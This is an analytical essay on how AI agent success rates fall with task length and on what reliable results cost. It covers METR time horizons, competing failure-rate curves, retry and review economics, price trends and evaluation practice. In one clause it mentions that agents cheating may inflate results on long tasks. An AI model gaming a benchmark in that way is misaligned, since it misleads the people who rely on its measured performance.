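The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR. It gives each task a length, usually the average time skilled people took to complete it, and runs an agent on the task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon likewise. Neither measures how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

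Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, so its success rate halves with every additional 50% horizon $h$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the task. If the chance of failure per unit of time is constant, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. If $h$ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its 80% horizon would be $0.32h$.

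Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model badly. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which under that model implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon on its original task suite was 27 minutes. On the newer suite it is 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The table compares that file's estimates with Ord's prediction.

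| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon estimated by METR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) |

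For four of the six models, the constant-rate prediction lies inside METR's interval, so none of those four results rules out a constant rate on its own. But all six estimates are below the predictions, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, had already found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate predicts a factor of about three.

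METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, because only five of its 228 tasks are that long, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is best read as "at least 16 hours". Its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes falls in a range where METR has more tasks, but it comes from the same fitted curve. Cheating may also inflate the results on long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

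### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An agent like this will fail some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon.

Suppose, for example, that the failure rate is constant within each task, but the chance of success halves with every hour on half the tasks and with every 16 hours on the rest. With these invented numbers, the 50% horizon for the whole set is about 3 hours. A single constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the mixture's is 40 minutes.

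METR also fits a different curve from Ord's:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged roughly 0.6 in the original study, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 58 minutes for Opus 4.5.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a third curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis. Its shape parameter $\kappa$ is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his constant-rate proposal. He puts $\kappa$ at about 0.6 for most models, compared with 0.37 for people.

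Hamilton suggests that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do so better. The mixture above provides another explanation. Its overall failure rate also falls with length, even though no agent improves during a task, because the hard tasks fail early. The human figure may be lower partly because it pools people of different skill. Hamilton points out that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

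The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs very high reliability. These example calculations all use a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and the typical slopes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 58 minutes | 86 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. Ord estimates an even larger gap between their 99% horizons but calls those horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

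None of the three curves, at its typical slope, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 27 minutes. Ord was puzzled by the result and suspects noise, which seems likely now that the newer suite gives 49 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. In that range, a slight change in success rate can change the horizon greatly, so a model with a 27-minute horizon may perform only a little worse than one with a much longer horizon.

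The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

OpenAI's own research work offers a rough independent test, which METR's curve fits much better than a constant error rate does. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks twice as long. For the longer tasks, a constant error rate would predict 21% (0.46 squared), while METR's curve with its usual slope predicts 32%. In March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant error rate would predict 5% and METR's curve 14%.

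The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of two to three hours on this work, far below the benchmark's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing.

Benchmark tasks may also be unusually forgiving. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Mistakes do much more harm when an agent can't undo them, as when it has just sent a payment.

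### Ten models on short and long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) directly measured how success falls as tasks get longer. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded with the simpler scaffold, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

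| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 51.5 |
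| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but Khanal and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that success falls faster than the multiplication rule predicts. They treat the 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that. The paper cites Qwen3 30B, one of the two that didn't. It attributes the faster decline to errors that occur together, but at a given failure rate per step, such errors make success on long tasks more likely.

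The number of steps in a task seems to matter more than how long the task takes a person. Khanal and colleagues also used a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks. From the shortest to the longest tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

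Many failures on long tasks happened at the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. About a third of its runs on the longest tasks failed, so most of those failures can't have come from small errors building up over a long run.

The paper also reports "meltdowns", in which an agent stops behaving coherently partway through a task. On the longest tasks, meltdowns occurred in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in no more than 4% of any other model's. Khanal and colleagues think stronger models melt down more often because they try more ambitious strategies.

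The detector is too crude to show that. It flags a run when the entropy of the tools used in five consecutive calls exceeds 1.711 bits, which happens only if the agent uses at least four different tools. It can therefore flag an agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, but it never flags one stuck repeating the same call. The researchers have not yet checked the detector against hand-labelled runs.

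Another of their measures is the variance of success on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. It was also highest for the best models, at about 2.5. They advise buyers to look for a high value, but the ratio is largely determined by the success rates. When a success rate $p$ falls from 93.3% to 83.2%, as DeepSeek V3's did, the variance of a pass/fail outcome, $p(1-p)$, rises by a factor of 2.2. A model that stayed at 93% would be more dependable but would score only 1.

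The same four models led on both short and long tasks, although Khanal and colleagues say that rankings change substantially between the two. Some gaps did widen with task length, such as the one between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were about equal on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

They also say that the ranking by reliability per dollar changes sharply, but they don't publish that ranking. Their prices show how it could change. DeepSeek V3 costs $0.14 per million input tokens and Llama 3.3 70B costs $0.10. If both models read the same number of tokens and output costs are ignored, Llama has about 13% more successes per dollar than DeepSeek on the shortest tasks and 4% fewer on the longest.

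### What extra computation buys on a long task

Extra reasoning can lower the failure rate of each step. In *ScrambleToolBench*, it raised the number of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 11 to 20. The initial 11 corresponded to a success rate of about 89% per task, so a moderate improvement on each task was enough to nearly double the number of completed episodes.

Retrying a whole task helps only if the agent sometimes solves it. If GPT-5 really never solves a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, unlimited retries with a perfect verifier would raise its success rate there from about half to two thirds.

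Checkpoints, which let an agent save verified progress and resume from it, make retries much more effective. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, an agent that can attempt the whole task twice, with a perfect verifier at the end, succeeds 60% of the time. If a perfect verifier instead checks the work after every ten steps and the agent can retry each failed block once, the success rate rises to 91% and the agent takes fewer steps on average. But if the verifier misses half of the faulty blocks, the rate falls to 58%.

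Khanal and colleagues call splitting long tasks the most effective way to improve reliability, and project gains of 13 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and 41.5 for Qwen3 30B. They didn't test this, and the projection assumes that a split task succeeds as often as a single part does, when in fact every part must succeed. At DeepSeek's 92.9% success rate on short tasks, all four parts of a split task would succeed 74% of the time, which is worse than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting. A perfect verifier and one retry per part would raise the figure to 98%, so the gain comes from checking and retrying the parts.

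*On economics of A S I agents*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that splitting a task among fresh agents is always worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts with the high failure rate seen early in a run. This would be true if agents became more reliable as they worked. But if the failure rate falls only because some tasks are easier than others, switching to a fresh agent loses only the previous agent's knowledge of the earlier work.

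There is little direct evidence that self-review helps on long tasks. On Simhadri's shorter tasks, it helped with mathematics but hardly at all when the agent had to find documents.

The second scaffold that Khanal and colleagues tested let agents save notes and added them to the prompt at every step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, no model's partial-credit score improved, and Kimi K2.5's fell by 0.14. The notes used up part of a fixed allowance of steps and tokens, so the result might differ with larger limits.

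Large budgets have bought little on at least one open-ended task. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. By that estimate, the agents were better value than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

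## What a dependable result costs

Retrying with a cheap model is often the cheapest way to get a correct answer, as long as there is a reliable way to catch its mistakes. Without one, the cost depends mainly on how much damage an undetected mistake causes, and a more expensive model or a human reviewer may save more than it costs.

### Cost per success

The cost per correct answer is the cost of an attempt, $c$, divided by its chance of success, $p$. If attempts are independent and a free, perfect check catches every failure, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so $c/p$ is also the expected cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues named this measure in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 2.2 cents, compared with 41 cents for one that costs 40 cents per attempt and is right 97% of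 the time.

The expected cost of a correct answer is calculated separately for each problem, because average accuracy can hide tasks that are expensive to get right. Suppose a model solves half of a company's tasks on 99% of attempts and the other half on 10%. Its average accuracy is 54.5%, which suggests 1.8 attempts per success, but retrying every task until it succeeds takes an average of 5.5 attempts per task.

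If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, so Erol and colleagues let a human expert step in whenever that is cheaper. With this option, the average problem on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition cost $2.03 with o3-mini and $14.01 with GPT-4o. When they recalculated with Indian wages, the o3-mini figure fell to $0.49, although token prices stayed the same. Most of the $2.03 therefore probably paid for human work on problems that o3-mini failed.

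They also report that voting over three or four answers gave no economic benefit on any of six benchmarks. Voting could not have lowered the cost per success, because $k$ answers cost $k$ times as much as one, and the chance that any of them is right is at most $kp$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right. The measure also assumes that someone can recognise a right answer, which would make voting unnecessary.

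Assuming that checking is free also makes guessing look too cheap. Erol and colleagues had a small model answer four-option science questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with an expert as fallback. If checking each answer cost $1, the guesser would cost about $4 per correct answer.

Spending more per attempt lowers the cost of a success only if the success rate $p$ rises by a larger factor than the cost per attempt $c$. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the raw description of one software fault repaired it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. High effort would therefore have a lower cost per success if each attempt cost less than 2.1 times as much. Rewriting the description in a structured form also raised the success rate, to 99.6% across ten versions. But this was the most striking of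 five tasks, and on four of them success was near its ceiling under almost every condition.

### When nobody catches the mistake

If a company uses whatever answer it gets, and each wrong one causes a loss $L$, the expected cost of a task is

$$c + (1-p)L$$

The loss includes the value of the right answer that the company didn't get. For the two models above, the costs are equal when

$$0.02 + 0.10L = 0.40 + 0.03L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{0.38}{0.07} \approx 5.43$$

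The more expensive model is worth its price only when an undetected error costs more than $5.43. That threshold might rule it out for tagging photographs but easily justify it for issuing refunds.

For 6 cents, a majority vote among three of the cheap model's answers would be right 97.2% of the time if the model's mistakes were independent and each question had two possible answers. But models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real gain could be much smaller.

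Human review changes the cost calculation again. The next table assumes that a reviewer costs $2 per answer (two minutes at $60 an hour) and never rejects a correct answer. When the reviewer rejects an answer, the model tries again and the reviewer checks the new answer too. All the numbers are invented.

| Method | Cost per task if an error costs $1 | $20 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, no review | $0.12 | $2.02 | $10.02 |
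| Dear model, no review | $0.43 | $1.00 | $3.40 |
| Cheap model, reviewer catches every error | $2.24 | $2.24 | $2.24 |
| Dear model, reviewer catches every error | $2.47 | $2.47 | $2.47 |
| Cheap model, reviewer misses one error in five | $2.22 | $2.63 | $4.37 |
| Dear model, reviewer misses one error in five | $2.47 | $2.58 | $3.07 |

With a perfect reviewer, the expensive model is the best choice only for losses between $5.43 and about $61. Above that, having a person check the cheap model's answers costs less. With a reviewer who misses one error in five, the expensive model is the best choice for any loss above $5.43, and reviewing its answers becomes worthwhile at about $86.

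The reviewer's wage also matters. Once a perfect review costs more than $4.87, the more expensive model costs less overall even if a person checks every answer, because the reviewer has fewer wrong answers to reject.

Real price gaps can be much larger than the one in this example. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced data-analysis agents at October 2026 list prices and found that an average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model. If nobody reviews the answers and each error costs $100, Astra has to make at least 8.4 fewer errors per 100 tasks to justify its extra cost. Orchestration, which coordinates several agents on one task, multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

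### Cheaper capability, dearer frontier

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token counts from benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
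|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall in price by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for the software benchmark rests on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes no fall at all. This makes the figures less useful for budgeting for agents, because the software benchmark is the only one of the three that resembles agent work. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of about 31 a year in the top band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

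Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the leading result costs ten times more than the last. A buyer satisfied with last year's performance therefore saves money, while one who always wants the best model pays more each year.

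Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a slower decline using a different method. He estimates that list prices per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from newer models offering more capability at similar prices. The capability-adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026.

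Converted from logarithms, Zhu's estimates show the cost per completed task rising 36% a year in the series that starts in April 2025, rising 120% in the one from September 2025, and falling 38% in the one from March 2026. None of these trends can be distinguished from no change. Zhu had token counts from only one point, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. He has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version.

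Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that estimate tracks the cheapest option across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. His task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier, so they can't confirm or refute it. Zhu found that the prices of existing models barely moved, so a company that keeps the same model for years should expect a far smaller saving.

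### Are agents getting more expensive?

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, but not how much the agent costs to run. Ord estimated that cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of performance against spending. He divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a person's wage.

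On the chart, each agent's time horizon rises quickly with spending at first and then levels off. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly rate the agent's sweet spot. The rates at these points range from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. He also marks a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

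Agents cost far more per hour on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. These rates apply whether or not an attempt succeeds, and about half of attempts fail at the two longer lengths. By the cost-of-pass formula, a success on a two-hour task would cost about $480 with GPT-5, twice the engineer's $240.

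Ord found that agents with longer time horizons cost more per hour, and concluded that there is "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, agents would be able to complete tasks of a given length well before companies could afford to use them for those tasks. But he lists serious limits. The chart covers few models, and METR may have estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, which could make the estimates several times too high.

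Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly responds to another Ord essay, on reinforcement learning, but it also discusses his figures for agent costs. It argues that he considered only models that were the best available at release, so his figures don't measure how quickly a given capability gets cheaper. On the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

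Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In its example, which uses the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. At the slowest rate, it would cost $2,000. This reply weakens Ord's claim about how long high costs last, but it doesn't show he was wrong about costs at launch.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that rising bills don't always make AI agents less competitive with people. An agent may cost more because it is doing a larger job, which would also cost more with a person. Agents become less competitive only when the cost of their compute rises relative to the cost of having a person do the same job.

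In a reply to Ord, Redwood Research reports that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% horizon has not risen across successive frontier models. Even with AI spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. This result, together with the doubts about Ord's price data, makes a general rise in hourly costs look unlikely. Ord's narrower observation, that a given agent becomes much worse value as it nears the limit of what it can do, still holds.

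A shortage of computing capacity could also interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage would make the most capable models more expensive, particularly for agents that process long histories.

### Budgeting for a cost that varies

The same task can use very different amounts of computation from one run to the next, which Princeton's resource-consistency metric tries to measure. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely across tasks and runs, and that higher use did not bring higher success rates. Even a single question can occasionally cost far more than usual to answer, as in Moon's mathematics test.

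Token counts alone are a poor guide to cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that when an agent ran at low effort, output made up 3.6% of its tokens but 53.6% of its cost at Kimi K3's list prices. So a run that rereads a long history from the cache may cost less than one that uses fewer tokens overall but writes more output.

Retries also make the cost vary from task to task. If each attempt succeeds half the time, a task takes two attempts on average, but completing 99% of tasks requires budgeting for up to seven attempts per task.

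A budget needs to account for rare, expensive runs as well as the mean cost. In an invented example, 95% of runs cost $0.50 and 5% cost $10, for a mean of just under $1. A company running 100 tasks should expect to pay about $98, but it needs about $136 to have a 19-in-20 chance of covering the total. With 10,000 tasks, it needs only about 3.5% more than the expected total for the same chance, because the share of expensive runs varies less across more tasks. This doesn't hold if the expensive runs share a cause, such as a software update that sends every agent into a loop.

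A spending limit on each run cuts off the most expensive runs but loses some successes. Suppose that the $0.50 runs succeed 80% of the time and the $10 runs 40%. Stopping any run that reaches $2 would lower the success rate from 78% to 76% and the cost per success from $1.25 to $0.76. Dong and Shigida likewise found that a finite limit on each agent attempt gave the best value on programming contest problems. The right limit depends on the work, since long runs may be the only ones that solve the hardest tasks.

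### The last few points

Very high reliability takes little extra compute if the check is perfect and attempts are independent. If a model solves every task 90% of the time, allowing a second attempt raises success to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. The average number of attempts rises only from 1 to 1.11.

In real workloads, later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks. If a model solves a task one time in ten, it needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and 44 for a 99% chance. More attempts don't remove mistakes that the checker can't detect, so further improvement may require a different kind of check, often by a person.

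The cost of avoiding each error then rises steeply. In the break-even example, the more expensive model avoids seven errors per 100 tasks at $5.43 each. If each further doubling of the price, from 40 cents to 80 cents and then to $1.60, halves the remaining errors, the first doubling avoids errors at about $27 each and the second at about $107. The cost per avoided error quadruples because the second doubling adds twice as much expense as the first and avoids half as many errors.

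It is unclear how closely real systems follow such a curve. Zhu, like Gundlach and colleagues, measures prices against benchmark scores, which don't show whether a model succeeds every time. Erol and colleagues work only with averages and leave variance to future research, while Ord's and Redwood's comparisons use the 50% horizon. Rare failures are also expensive to measure. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about three times in 3,000 runs, and at Astra's $8.46 per task those runs would cost about $25,000.

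The price of high reliability may also be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. Part of the fall in prices comes from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A company that moves to a cheaper model with the same score should therefore compare the two models' failures on its own tasks before counting the price difference as a saving.

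## How to evaluate a deployed system

A test score applies to a model with a particular effort setting, scaffold and budget, and changing any of these can change the score greatly. To learn how a system will behave in use, a company has to test the version it plans to deploy with tasks like those its users bring. If it needs very low failure rates, it will also need far more test runs than most benchmarks include.

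### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its scoring takes into account how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for two scaffolds, or harnesses, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact a long history instead of cutting it off.

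| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, max for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. When both harnesses run at max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

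How much extra reasoning effort improves the score depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, going from no reasoning to max raised the score by 27.5 points, although low effort did worse than none. On the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changed the score, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. Higher effort was generally cheaper on both harnesses. A model that works out a game's rules probably needs fewer moves, and each move is a paid call.

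OpenAI had already shown how much memory settings matter with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Neither OpenAI's figures nor ARC Prize's show how much each setting contributed.

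It is easy to compare scores from different conditions by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products. It benefits from the higher score, but the advice is sound for customers who use those settings. A customer whose software discards the model's reasoning may get results closer to the lower score. ARC Prize now reports both scores, since the Standard harness makes it easier to compare companies. Its co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The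 Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He also wants testers to report the settings and cost clearly.

### What a system could do and what users will get

Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the most the model can achieve. A test with a small compute budget may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find, so the test should allow large budgets and many attempts, and count any success. A company choosing a customer service agent should instead test what its customers will receive, using the budget it will pay for, scoring only the answer the customer sees, and repeating the runs.

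The AI Security Institute's advice mainly serves the first purpose. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, because a single score doesn't show whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or run out of tokens. The range also indicates what people could achieve with different levels of resources, up to those of well-funded attackers.

They also ask evaluators to document how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets, and whether the budget goes to one long run or several short ones. The best way to divide a budget can change with its size. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the threshold was between 23 and 30 million tokens.

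McFadyen and colleagues advise tracking progress by comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. A buyer can use the same kind of curve of score against budget, reading it at the budget the company will allow, provided the scoring counts only the delivered answer. Buyers comparing different models should match the budgets in dollars rather than tokens.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton recommend running an agent repeatedly with varied prompts and conditions, as they did in their own study. They also recommend repeating the tests over time, since an agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a contained pilot into production.

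How reliable an agent must be depends on how much it does alone. If a programmer reviews every suggestion, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful even if nobody can predict its failures. The same agent would be unacceptable if it changed customers' accounts without review. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, so passing a reliability test should be necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

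### Reliability for particular users

Two companies can use the same model with the same settings and see different failure rates, because they give it different work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim must therefore name the users and the conditions of use. If $P(d)$ is the share of requests of type $d$ and $f(d)$ is the system's failure rate on that type, then

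$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_d P(d)\,f(d)$$

Software engineers call the distribution $P$ the operational profile. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A company would see about 87% success if 90% of its requests resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed.

Requests of the same type also vary in wording and layout. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old model, by up to 76 points. That figure compares the best and worst formats and doesn't show how often users write in the worst one. A test needs to include different wordings and layouts about as often as users write them, so real requests are better than invented paraphrases.

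Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail. Fault-finding uses difficult and suspicious cases, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in ordinary use. A count of faults is also a poor measure of reliability. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

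Zhao illustrates a usable claim with a system that answers billing disputes. The unit is one complete conversation, and only serious failures count, such as wrong billing advice or disclosure of private data. The company accepts the system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail this way. In Zhao's invented result, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not yet accept the system. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but there is not enough evidence to be 95% confident that it is.

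Observing 13 failures in 720 independent conversations would give about these figures. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimated rate would be the same, but the bound would fall just below 2.5%.

Zhao presents the proposal as a research agenda and has not validated it as a whole. It covers language-model services, and extending it to agents would take further work. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so the average failure rate among ordinary users may greatly understate the risk.

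### How many runs a claim needs

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table gives worked examples at $2 per run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Cost | Runs needed with one failure |
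|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $58 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $598 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,990 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $59,912 | about 47,400 |

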